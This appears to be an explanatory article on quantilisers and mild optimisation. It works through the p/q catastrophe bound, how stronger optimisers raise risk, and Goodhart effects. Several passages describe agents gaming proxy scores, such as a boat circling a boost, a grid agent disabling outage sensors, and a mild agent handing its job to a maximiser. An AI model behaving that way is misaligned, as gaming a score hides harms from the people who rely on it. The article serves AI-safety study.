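# How optimiser strength affects the risk of catastrophe from quantilisers and other mild optimisers

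## Quantilisers, base distributions and what it means for an optimiser to be stronger

A quantiliser is a theoretical design for an artificial agent. It picks a plan at random from the better part of a trusted collection of plans, whereas an ordinary optimiser takes the best plan it can find. Jessica Taylor developed the idea in 2015 and 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. If disasters are rare enough in the trusted collection, they remain fairly rare among the plans the agent carries out, even if its goal is somewhat wrong. Whether that still holds for a stronger agent depends on what is meant by "stronger", which can refer to at least five different changes.

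### The pull towards extreme plans

Designers seldom manage to write down everything they want from an AI system, so they give it a proxy score, a number that approximates what they want. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the plan with the highest score. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximiser that trades on the stock market. If its score counts only the money it makes, it has no reason to avoid a trade that also crashes the market. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that the score leaves out.

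A nearly right score often doesn't lead to nearly right plans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why in a 2014 remark quoted in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. When a score depends on only some of the variables, the best-scoring solution often sets the others to extreme values. All the variables depend on the same limited time, money and matter, so gaining the last bit of score tends to use up whatever remains for the others.

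*Edge instantiation*, a reference entry on this tendency, discusses an old proposal to build an AI that would learn the goal of making humans smile from pictures of smiling people. Making each smile as small as possible allows the most smiles, so the top-scoring plan fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. The vagueness of the word "smile" is only part of the problem. A random pick from the things people ordinarily call smiles would be harmless, and the AI would arrive at the microscopic faces only by searching for the highest-scoring option.

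Adding the missing variables to the score does not always help. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) diagrams a score that rises with both the number of meals prepared and customer satisfaction. The highest physically achievable score still occurs at zero satisfaction, because the score trades one off against the other at the wrong rate. The paper acknowledges that, on an optimistic reading, it shows only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that designers are likely to end up with one.

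*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several small cases of the same problem from ordinary machine learning. An agent that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by circling tightly to hit one boost repeatedly, without completing the race. Simulated creatures rewarded for speed evolved large legs and fell over.

Taylor stated the problem statistically in a January 2016 post, *Another view of quantilizers*. A factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one with an astronomically high output is probably a disaster for the owner. So a score can be accurate on average, over the plans people normally consider, and still be wildly wrong about a few rare ones. Suppose the score is one unit too high on average across a million equally likely plans. It could still be exactly right about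 999,999 of them and a million units too high for the last, in which case a maximiser would pick the last.

None of the game-playing agents did any damage, partly because they could do very little. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents whose score depends only on outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable maximiser of virtually any such proxy ends in catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot maximising some arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to get it. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results. Their setting assumes that maximising an unrelated goal turns out much worse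 than acting at random, which a sceptic could reject. But if they are right, the danger comes from competence, and it would be useful to have a way to use a competent agent without letting it fully maximise its proxy.

### Mild optimisation

Mild optimisation, sometimes called soft optimisation, means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives the example of a powerful AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser would paint one car and stop, whereas a maximiser might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars.

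Mildness has to be a property of the search as well as of the goal. If the designers cap the score so that one pink car earns full marks, a maximiser will still go on, because it is never quite certain that there is a pink car. A second car, or a guard around the first, can raise the probability of at least one pink car from 0.999 to 0.9999. The plan with the extra effort then ranks higher, and some further effort would nearly always raise the probability again. Telling the agent to keep its side effects small runs into a similar difficulty, because a maximiser would drive the measure of side effects as close to zero as it could and would be likely to find any flaw in that measure.

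In 2016 Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems were already mild optimisers because they lacked the resources to optimise harder. Programmers sometimes impose this limit on purpose, for example by making a chess program look fewer moves ahead so that it is a more enjoyable opponent. This mildness disappears once the system has more computing power or a better algorithm. In satisficing, an older proposal, the agent accepts any plan that clears a set threshold, but the first such plan it finds may be extreme.

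Taylor's alternative limits how sharply the agent selects without limiting its intelligence. She posted the idea online in September 2015, and her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appears in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a collection of papers from a 2016 workshop. *Quantilization*, another reference entry, describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build, and the procedure below is best read that way.

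### How a quantiliser chooses

Unlike a maximiser, a quantiliser needs a base distribution and a cutoff q. The base distribution assigns a probability to every plan the agent might select, and the designers believe it to be ordinary and safe. MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The cutoff q is the fraction of the base distribution that the agent keeps.

1. Rank all the plans in the base distribution by their expected proxy score.
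2. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up the base probabilities, until the sum reaches q.
3. Discard everything below that point.
4. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, giving each a probability equal to its base probability divided by q.

In Carey's definition, the plan at which the sum crosses q receives whatever probability is left over, instead of its base probability divided by q. For example, if q is 0.01 and the three best plans have base probabilities of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.008, the best plan gets 0.4 and the next gets 0.3. Dividing by q would give the third plan 0.8, but only 0.3 remains, so it gets 0.3 and every lower plan gets nothing.

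The agent is therefore at most 1/q times as likely to choose any given plan as the base distribution is. This ratio of probabilities is called the density ratio, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always chooses the plan it rates highest, even if a human would choose that plan only once in a billion lifetimes.

At q = 1, the quantiliser keeps every plan, so the ranking has no effect and it imitates its base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among plans with non-zero probability under the base distribution. At every value of q, it excludes plans with zero base probability, however well they would score. MIRI describes the agent at intermediate values of q as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

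Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, one of them catastrophic. The catastrophic share p is the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution is catastrophic when this agent carries it out, so here p is one in a million, or 10^-6. With q = 0.01, the agent keeps the top 10,000 plans. If the bad plan is among them, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, and otherwise it is zero. In general, the chance never exceeds p/q. A maximiser choosing from the same plans would cause the catastrophe for certain if the bad plan scored highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, and nobody has to inspect each one to know that.

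The designers still have to find a suitable base distribution, which Taylor and colleagues considered the main problem with quantilisers. A random plan from the top 1% of the distribution must be good enough to do the job, and a random plan from the whole distribution must be safe. These requirements are in tension, especially for harder jobs.

Part of the early interest in quantilisers came from a different worry, that a mild agent might build a maximiser and hand the job over to it. Nothing in a satisficer's goal rules this out, since the maximiser's results would clear the threshold. The key idea in *Mild optimization* is that a quantiliser is not equally content to rewrite itself as a maximiser. MIRI's explanation is that the agent will rarely delegate to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre by the standards of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency*, however, finds no special reason for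 a quantilising agent to preserve the procedure when it improves itself or builds other agents. Much seems to depend on the base distribution. If it reflects what software engineers do, for example, writing an optimiser is ordinary. A plan to build an unsafe maximiser counts towards p like any other catastrophic plan.

### Five ways to be stronger

A new generation of AI systems usually gets stronger in several ways at once. For a quantiliser, these need to be considered separately because they affect different terms of the calculation. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software behind an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Suppose the million plans are changes that such an agent could make to the software.

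The most direct way to strengthen the agent is to lower q. An operator who finds that the changes barely reduce outages might lower the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001. The agent then draws from the best 100 plans, and if the catastrophic one is among them, its chance of being drawn rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The share p stays the same because neither the base distribution nor the agent's ability to carry out plans has changed. *Embedded Agency* describes the accepted level of risk, which fixes the cutoff, as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

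More accurate ranking changes neither p nor q. An agent with a better simulator of the grid predicts each plan's score more accurately, so its slice still holds 10,000 plans, but different ones. If the catastrophic plan disables the sensors that report outages, a crude simulator that does not model the sensors may rank it near the bottom, while an accurate one predicts that reported outages will drop to zero and ranks it near the top. Better ranking can therefore raise the chance of catastrophe from zero to one in 10,000, but no higher. It can also lower the chance by moving the bad plan out of the slice. The better simulator is more accurate only about the proxy score, which does not help with harms the score omits.

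A third way for an optimiser to be stronger is to choose from plans made by a more capable source. The utility might replace a base distribution of changes that its engineers would write with one of changes that a much more capable system would propose. *Edge instantiation* describes what can happen when an agent gains new options. An agent with the goal of producing smiles may at first be able to do so only by making people happy, so it appears to work as intended, and later gain the option of the microscopic faces. If 50 of the new million plans are catastrophic, p has risen fifty-fold while q has stayed at 0.01, and all 50 could be in the top 10,000. p need not rise, since a more capable system might also write safer code, but an estimate of p based on the engineers' plans no longer applies.

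An agent's skill at carrying out plans also changes p, even if the plans stay the same. Marklund and colleagues point out that a coding agent taking random actions is unlikely to bring down the grid, because it takes considerable skill even to write a change that the reviewers accept. Suppose that 100 of the million plans would cause a collapse if they succeeded, and that a clumsy agent succeeds with such a plan one time in 100. Then p is 100 in a million times one in 100, or 10^-6. With a skilled agent that always succeeds, p becomes 10^-4. At q = 0.01, the highest possible chance of catastrophe rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Lowering the cutoff to 0.0001 with the clumsy agent would have the same effect. This is why the definition of p includes the agent that carries the plan out. A value of p that tests correctly establish for a weak agent can be far too low for a more skilled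 successor.

Finally, an agent can be stronger because it acts for longer. If the grid agent makes a fresh choice every day, p and q stay the same for each choice. When the harm lies in single plans, the risk accumulates slowly, to at most about 1% after 100 days. The risk can grow much faster when harm comes from a combination of changes. Over two days there are 10^12 possible pairs of plans, and drawing each day's plan from the top 10,000 limits the agent to 10^8 of them. Each of those pairs is 10,000 times likelier than under the base distribution, and each further day multiplies that factor by 100. Over n days, the agent selects as narrowly as if its cutoff were q^n. MIRI's announcement listed repeated games among the settings where Taylor had shown that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly.

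## The bound on catastrophe and what better ranking of plans does to it

For a single choice, the proof that the risk of catastrophe is at most p/q takes only a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't depend on how well the agent ranks plans. The bound is therefore the same for an agent that ranks its plans perfectly and one that ranks them at random, although their actual risks can differ greatly within it.

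### Proving the ceiling

B(x) is the probability of a plan x under the base distribution, and S(x) is the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. Carey first proves that S(x) is at most B(x)/q. A plan can fall in one of three places in the ranking, and the inequality holds in each.

1. If the plan is above the cutoff, S(x) equals B(x)/q by definition.
2. If the plan is below the cutoff, S(x) is zero.
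3. If the running total of base probability crosses q at this plan, the plan gets whatever probability is left over. Together with the plans above it, it has a base probability of at least q, so giving all of them B(x)/q would use up at least all the probability there is. The leftover therefore can't exceed B(x)/q.

The probability S(x) that a quantiliser chooses plan x is at most 1/q times the base distribution's probability B(x). Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of plan x. The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is the sum of S(x) times c(x) over all plans. Replacing every S(x) with B(x)/q cannot decrease that sum, and the new sum is the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by q. In MIRI's examples, the quantiliser's expected hidden cost is at most ten times the base distribution's when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

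The replacement works only because c(x) is never negative. If some plans had negative costs, meaning hidden benefits, putting more weight on them would shrink the sum, and the inequality could fail.

The bound on catastrophe is a special case. Let c(x) be the probability that plan x ends in catastrophe when this agent carries it out. The average of c(x) over the base distribution is p by definition, so the agent's chance of catastrophe is at most p/q. The chance equals p/q when all the catastrophic plans lie above the cutoff. If p is at least q, the bound is 1 or more and rules nothing out.

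A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introductory post about quantilisers, asked whether a superintelligence could crowd the top of the ranking with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. The commenter compared this to a family scheme in which children earn points for trying new foods, which leads to frequent arguments about how small a change makes an old food count as new. Another commenter replied that the agent does not write the list of plans, but selects from samples of a distribution that somebody else trusts. If this base distribution contains a thousand variants of a dangerous plan, all thousand count towards p. Relabelling one plan as a thousand divides its base probability among them without adding to the total. This reply assumes that the agent does not help make the base distribution.

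Nobody can list every plan, so a real quantiliser would have to work from samples. A commenter on the same post suggests drawing many plans and choosing at random among the best of them. The bound still holds under this method. Suppose the agent draws 10,000 plans and picks one of the top 100 at random. A plan with base probability B(x) is drawn 10,000 × B(x) times on average, and each draw has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being picked. S(x) is therefore at most 100 × B(x), the same as for an ideal quantiliser with q = 0.01. Training a neural network to imitate the top slice is less safe, because the network reproduces the intended distribution only approximately. Carey warns that it may then perform worse than the guarantee.

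### Why no other strategy scores higher

An agent could satisfy the same limit by ignoring the ranking and imitating the base distribution, but it would gain nothing over ordinary plans. Taylor proved that a quantiliser gets the highest expected proxy score of any strategy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible non-negative hidden cost function.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that this requirement caps the probability of each plan x at B(x)/q. Suppose a strategy S chose some plan x* with probability greater than B(x*)/q. If the cost is 1/B(x*) for that plan and zero for every other, the base distribution's expected cost is 1, while the strategy's is S(x*)/B(x*), which is more than 1/q, so the strategy breaks the requirement. A plan that the base distribution never produces must have probability zero, because its cost could be arbitrarily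 large without affecting the base distribution's expected cost.

The second step is to maximise the expected score under those caps. The agent has a total probability of 1 to distribute among the plans. If a plan is below its cap while a lower-scoring plan has any probability, moving probability from the lower-scoring plan to the higher-scoring one raises the expected score. The expected score is therefore highest under the quantiliser's rule, which fills the best plan to its cap, then the next best, and so on down the ranking until the probability runs out.

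A commenter on *Explained Simply* considers this theorem, more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, the important part of the quantiliser work. On this reading, quantilising is the sensible choice for someone who can specify a safe way of acting but knows nothing about the hidden costs except that they are never negative.

One suggestion in the same discussion is to sample from between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of the top 10%, in case the very best-scoring plans are suspect. This band also contains a tenth of the base probability, so its density ratio is also at most ten. It therefore protects no better against an unknown cost than the top 10% does, and it scores lower. It would help only if the designers had reason to think that the harm is concentrated at the very top. The person who replied to the suggestion doubted that moving the band down would make much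 difference in practice.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* derives the quantiliser differently, from an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. If the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the largest density ratio for any plan, the best strategy is a quantiliser whose cutoff depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty averages over plans instead, the agent may make particular plans far more likely than the base distribution does.

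This protection is against the worst case, so its value depends on how relevant the worst case is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some situations, or "states". It compares the quantiliser's randomness to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, an algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on certain unlucky ones. Shuffling protects against the unlucky cases but adds nothing if the list was already in random order. Similarly, if corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing at random from the top would achieve nothing. But in examples such as the boat that circled for its boost, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if they were scattered at random.

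Everitt and colleagues also work out how narrow the selection should be in a simple setting. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and rewards range from 0 to 1. High rewards are plentiful, with at least half the states having a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth having one of at least 0.9, and so on. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold.

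A higher threshold means more reward if the chosen state is sound, but it leaves fewer states to choose from, so any corrupt ones make up a larger share. If a fraction f of all states is corrupt, the best threshold for the worst case is 1 − √f. With 0.1% of states corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, and the agent chooses from at least 3% of the states. Its chance of choosing a corrupt one is at most about 3%, compared with 0.1% if it chose at random from all states. It loses at most about 0.06 of reward per step compared with an agent that knew the true rewards. Under the same conditions, the agents that try to maximise reward can lose nearly everything.

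Outside that setting, an agent usually has to choose between whole policies (rules for what to do in each state) instead of picking one state to stay in. Everitt and colleagues note that many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state, in which case sampling between them gives no protection. Each of these policies counts towards p in the p/q bound, so p can be large even if only one state is bad. They propose sampling between policies that get their reward from separate groups of states, but describe the resulting agent as unsuitable for practical use.

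### What a better ranking does to the risk

The proof of the bound depends only on the size of the top slice, not on which plans are in it, so a better ranking can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe but can't push it above the bound.

An example gives some idea of how far it moves. There are again a million equally likely plans, one of them catastrophic, and the cutoff is 0.01, so the ceiling is 100 in a million. Suppose the true proxy scores of the benign plans follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The best 1% of them then score above 2.33. The agent sees only estimates of the scores, each with an independent, normally distributed error. The figures that follow are an illustrative calculation, not results from a published study.

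If an agent's errors have a standard deviation of 3, its estimates are more spread out than the true scores, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or 3.16. The top 1% of estimates therefore begin at 2.33 × 3.16, or 7.36. A catastrophic plan that truly scores 4 gets into the top 1% only when the error adds at least 3.36 to its estimate, which happens about 13% of the time. If it gets in, the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing it, so the overall risk is about 13 in a million.

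| Standard deviation of the agent's errors | Average true score of the chosen plan | Risk per million if the catastrophic plan truly scores 4 | Risk per million if it truly scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 76 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 2.67 | 100 | 0 |

If an agent's estimates were pure noise, its risk of catastrophe would be p, or one in a million. If the catastrophic plan's true proxy score is 4, every improvement in ranking raises the risk, because the plan belongs in the top 1% by proxy score and a better agent is more likely to put it there. As the agent keeps improving, the risk levels off at 100 in a million.

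A catastrophic plan with a true score of 2 falls slightly below the cutoff, so a perfect ranker never chooses it, but a poor ranker sometimes does. As the standard deviation of the ranking errors shrinks, the risk rises to a peak of about 12 in a million at 0.6, then falls to about 8 in a million at 0.3 and well under 1 in a million at 0.1. A fairly good ranker is therefore the most likely to choose a catastrophic plan that falls just below the cutoff. Whether better ranking is dangerous depends on whether the catastrophic plans' true scores are above or below the cutoff.

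The agent with errors of 10 has a risk of 2.6 in a million, but a successor with perfect ranking could have nearly forty times that risk with the same plans and cutoff. Even a precise test of the first agent's risk would therefore be a poor guide to the second's. The ceiling applies to both agents, but only if the designers have an estimate of p and the better ranker is no better at carrying out plans.

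A maximiser is sometimes safer than a quantiliser here. Among a million benign plans, about 32 would score above 4, so a maximiser with perfect ranking would pass over a catastrophic plan with that score, while the quantiliser would still choose it once in 10,000 times. But if the catastrophic plan scored 6, there would be only about a one in a thousand chance that any benign plan beat it. The maximiser would then choose it almost every time, while the quantiliser would still choose it once in 10,000 times. The quantiliser therefore gives the same assurance to a designer who doesn't know whether the catastrophic plan would score 4 or 6.

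Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. A real agent would probably misjudge whole families of plans together, because it lacks knowledge relevant to all of them. If 50 catastrophic plans relied on the same trick, an agent that learned about the trick could move all 50 into the slice at once, and the risk would jump. The risk still couldn't exceed p/q, where p includes all 50 plans.

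### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

So far, we have assumed that hidden effects are only harmful. Carey drops this assumption in a framework called the robust reward problem. The agent has a set of possible plans, a base distribution that comes from human demonstrations, and an explicit reward, which is the proxy score. An implicit reward, which the agent never sees, represents everything else the designers care about. True performance is the sum of the two rewards.

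Some assumption has to connect the implicit reward to something the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues show why by proving that if any true reward could lie behind any observed reward, no agent can guarantee a result more than a factor of two better than the worst possible one. In their example, a household robot gets the maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. As far as the robot can tell, the faulty reward could just as well be the one for baking cakes.

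Carey assumes that the demonstrations are "k-adequate", meaning that their implicit reward is at least −k on average. A teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then show it in the demonstrations. Carey judges each strategy by the performance it can guarantee for every implicit reward that meets this condition. Which strategy is best depends on how good or bad the implicit reward of a single plan could be.

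If the implicit reward is never positive, then by the earlier argument a quantiliser's performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q, and no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser with the right cutoff. If explicit rewards again follow the standard normal distribution and k = 0.01, a quantiliser with perfect ranking guarantees a performance of about 1.7 at q = 0.1 and about 1.9 at q = 0.026, which is the best available. The guarantee falls back to about 1.7 at q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 it is −6.6, far worse than the −0.01 guaranteed by plain imitation. The guarantee falls at small q because the average explicit reward grows slowly as the slice narrows, while each tenfold cut in q multiplies k/q by ten.

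Better ranking doesn't change the theorem's bound on catastrophe, p/q, while q is fixed, but it can raise the bound indirectly by leading designers to lower q. An agent with errors of standard deviation 3 has less to gain from narrow selection, and its best cutoff by the same calculation is about 0.07. If the designers improve its ranking and then choose the cutoff again, they will lower it to 0.026. With p at one in a million, the bound then rises from about 14 to about 38 in a million.

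The guarantee weakens quickly once plans can have hidden benefits. If the implicit reward can be as high as a positive number c, a quantiliser's guarantee drops by a further c(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.01, the possible implicit loss rises from 1 when c is zero to 100 when c is 1. For example, suppose 99% of the demonstrated plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden loss of 100. The average implicit reward is −0.01, as the assumption allows, but if the ranking happens to keep exactly the bad 1%, the average becomes −100. When c is 1 and scores are standard normal, the quantiliser with the best guarantee has a q of about 0.8, so it does little more than discard the lowest-scoring fifth of the plans.

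A strategy has no guarantee, whatever the limit on hidden benefits, if it gives any probability to a plan that the demonstrations never include. Carey notes that this affects some common ways of combining imitation with optimisation. When actions vary continuously, as with the force on a robot's joint, any single action has zero probability under the base distribution. An algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to humans can therefore do unlimited damage in the worst case, even though it seems to take the demonstrations into account.

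There is no longer a reason to quantilise if the hidden harm a plan can do is limited but the hidden good is not. Suppose the implicit reward of a plan is never below −c. A maximiser then guarantees the highest explicit reward minus c, and an imitator guarantees the average explicit reward minus k. Carey's argument shows that no strategy has a better guarantee than the better of these two. (The theorem as printed puts every strategy at or below both figures, which would contradict the guarantees of the maximiser and the imitator. The proof supports only the weaker claim.) For example, a game-playing program can do no worse than lose the game. If its best plan scores 10, the worst hidden loss is 5, the average demonstrated score is 3 and k is 1, maximising guarantees 5 and imitating guarantees 2. If the worst hidden loss were as large as a real catastrophe, imitating would normally have the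 better guarantee.

When hidden losses and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the demonstrations guarantees a limit on expected loss. Any other strategy takes at least one plan more often than the demonstrations do, and at least one plan less often. Suppose the first plan has a hidden loss and the second a hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel in the demonstrations. The strategy's expected loss then grows without limit as the two effects grow. This is true even of a quantiliser that discards only the worst 1% of plans.

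That result concerns average performance, whereas the p/q bound concerns the probability of catastrophe. Hidden benefits can't make that probability negative, so the bound holds in every one of Carey's settings. But if hidden benefits can be large, a good average record for the base distribution no longer shows that its harms are small, because the benefits may have offset them. The lack of a worst-case guarantee doesn't mean that a quantiliser will do badly, and in Carey's experiments quantilisers outperformed maximisers in tasks where no such guarantee applied.

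### Butterfly effects

Taylor had raised a concrete version of this problem. Most ordinary actions may be either very good or very bad in the long run, because small changes have large and unpredictable consequences. A routine change to the grid software might alter which streets lose power on a given evening, which affects who meets whom and eventually who is born. A human engineer can't foresee any of this, and the good and bad consequences roughly cancel across all engineers' changes. A superintelligence might be able to tell the good changes from the bad. Its selection could then keep most of the expected harm in the base distribution without the benefit that used to offset it. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that the cases quantilisers handle poorly include those where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

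Designers can count the harms in two ways, and neither gives a useful bound. If they count only the harms, perhaps half of all ordinary plans are disastrous. With p at 0.5, p/q is above 1 for any cutoff q below 0.5. If they count harms net of benefits, the average looks fine, but some hidden costs are negative, so the inequality from the start of the proof no longer applies.

Selection does damage here only if the proxy score is correlated with the hidden effects. Otherwise, the good and bad effects cancel inside the top slice just as they do outside it. But even a weak correlation is enough. Suppose hidden effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1,000, in the same units as the proxy score, and have a correlation of −0.1 with it. A quantiliser with perfect ranking and a cutoff of 0.01 gains about 2.7 in proxy score and loses about 270 in hidden effects. If its ranking had errors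 with a standard deviation of 10, it would gain about 0.27 and lose about 27. In this illustrative calculation, the better ranker does ten times as much harm, even though the harm is spread thinly over everything the agent might do and there is no rare catastrophic plan to find.

Taylor left open how much of a problem this is in practice. An agent with a narrow, short-term goal has little reason to work out who will be born in fifty years, and its effects on such things should still cancel unless they are systematically linked to its score. But Russell's observation about shared resources suggests that this link may often exist and be negative, since whatever a plan uses to raise the proxy score is no longer available for other things. A more cautious cutoff doesn't help much. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.5 would cut the p/q ceiling by a factor of fifty, but in the example the hidden loss would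 fall only from about 270 to about 80.

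## When the highest-scoring plans are the catastrophic ones

A quantiliser's risk reaches p/q only if every catastrophic plan ranks above the cutoff. If the agent ranks plans perfectly and a fraction h of the catastrophic share lies above the cutoff, the risk is h × p/q. Lowering q raises p/q, but it may also lower h by excluding some catastrophic plans from the slice. The net effect depends on how proxy score and hidden cost are related across the base distribution.

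### What fills the top slice

Suppose 900,000 of a million equally likely plans are mediocre, 99,900 are good and score higher, and 100 are catastrophic and score highest of all. The good plans are harmless improvements on the mediocre ones, and only the catastrophic plans exploit a flaw in the score.

At q = 0.1 the agent keeps all the good plans and all the catastrophic ones, so it picks a catastrophic plan 0.1% of the time and a good one otherwise. A cutoff of 0.5 reduces the risk to 0.02%, but 80% of the plans the agent keeps are mediocre. A cutoff of 0.001 leaves 900 good plans and 100 catastrophic ones, and at 0.0001 only the 100 catastrophic plans remain. An operator who lowered q in small steps from 0.5 would see the results improve until q reached 0.1. Below 0.1, the good plans would look no better, but the risk would keep growing.

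If the 99,900 good plans are replaced with plans that have the same scores but do serious harm, no cutoff helps, because every high-scoring plan is now harmful. At q = 0.1 every plan in the slice is harmful, and a looser cutoff only dilutes the harmful plans with mediocre ones. The fault is in the proxy, and a quantiliser can't repair it. Since p is now 0.1, the ceiling at q = 0.1 is 100%, so designers who knew p could recognise the danger. They couldn't recognise it from the scores alone, because the harmful plans have the same scores as the good ones they replaced.

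Designers have some influence over whether the highest-scoring plans are catastrophic. Suppose the job is to make one paperclip, with the score capped at one, and the agent has some steel, a way to melt it and a manipulator arm. People can work out that a safe plan would finish this job. Small variations on that plan are probably safe too, so the top of the ranking should contain many safe plans. This works only for jobs that people already roughly know how to do.

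With a capped score, an agent could drop q and keep every plan that scores above some threshold. Benjamin Kolb points out in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for a 2025 research camp, that this is also a quantiliser. Its q is the share of the base distribution that reaches the threshold, so it changes whenever the base distribution does. If the threshold depends on the best available score, q can become tiny without anyone choosing it. Among a million plans with normally distributed scores, only about six typically score within 10% of the best. If a more capable source then adds a single plan with an enormous score, the threshold rises above every other plan's score and the agent becomes a maximiser. Kolb expects greater ability to bring "larger and more dangerous behavior spaces" as well as better search.

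### Errors with light and heavy tails

A real proxy's score is usually wrong about every plan, by varying amounts, and seldom divides plans so neatly into good and catastrophic. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) treats the score as the sum of a plan's true value and an independent error. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper models stronger optimisation as a higher threshold on the score, and examines how the average true value of the plans above the threshold changes as it rises. Training a real AI system involves more than this, as the paper acknowledges, but the threshold model is exact for a quantiliser that ranks perfectly by proxy score, because choosing from the top fraction q of plans is the same as choosing from those above a threshold.

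The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution, they become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are more than five above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, an error that is already large could easily have been much larger.

The table gives an illustrative calculation. True values follow the standard normal distribution. Both kinds of error have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the two proxies are equally well correlated with true value. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have that standard deviation.

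| Cutoff q | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 3.5 | 0.05 |

With normal errors, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the top 1% average about 3.8. True value and error contribute equally, so the average true value of these plans is about 1.9. Lowering q further keeps raising that average. A plan with a very high score is most likely both quite good and somewhat overrated, because an extreme amount of either is so improbable.

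With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value peaks at about 1.4 when q is 0.03, then falls as q gets smaller. At q = 0.001, a plan needs a score of about 6.2 to be in the slice. Only about one plan in a billion has a true value above 6, but about one in a thousand has an error that large, so nearly all the plans in the slice are there because of large errors in their scores.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the post, proves that selection eventually achieves nothing if the errors are heavy-tailed (strictly, "subexponential") and the tail of the true values is lighter by more than a linear factor. If instead the errors have tails lighter than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

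Even in the failing case, the average true value only falls back to that of an unselected plan. It can't fall further if the errors are independent, because for any given error, learning that the total exceeds the threshold can only raise one's estimate of the true value. In a comment on the post, the authors explain that their use of "catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another. For a quantiliser with a safe base distribution, this failure would waste effort but cause no disaster.

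Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post, found the independence assumption implausible. People usually worry about a proxy because it works in ordinary situations and fails in others. Smiles normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more artificial faces than people. Likewise, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kwa and Thomas had also expected the assumption to fail, because more ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate.

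If an evaluator's errors depend on the plans' true values, selecting high-scoring plans can do worse than choosing at random, even when the evaluator is unbiased. Suppose two plans in a million each have a true value of −1,000, and the evaluator overrates one and underrates the other by 2,000. Their errors average zero, but the overrated plan has the highest score. The appendix generalises this example, using errors that are as likely to be positive as negative and grow quickly as true value falls.

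Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases in which the error depends on the true value. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among plans that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is roughly m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no covariance, each extra unit of score brings about 0.67 units of true value. With a covariance of −0.6, it brings 1.33, because the proxy tends to underrate good plans, so high-scoring plans are on average better than their scores suggest.

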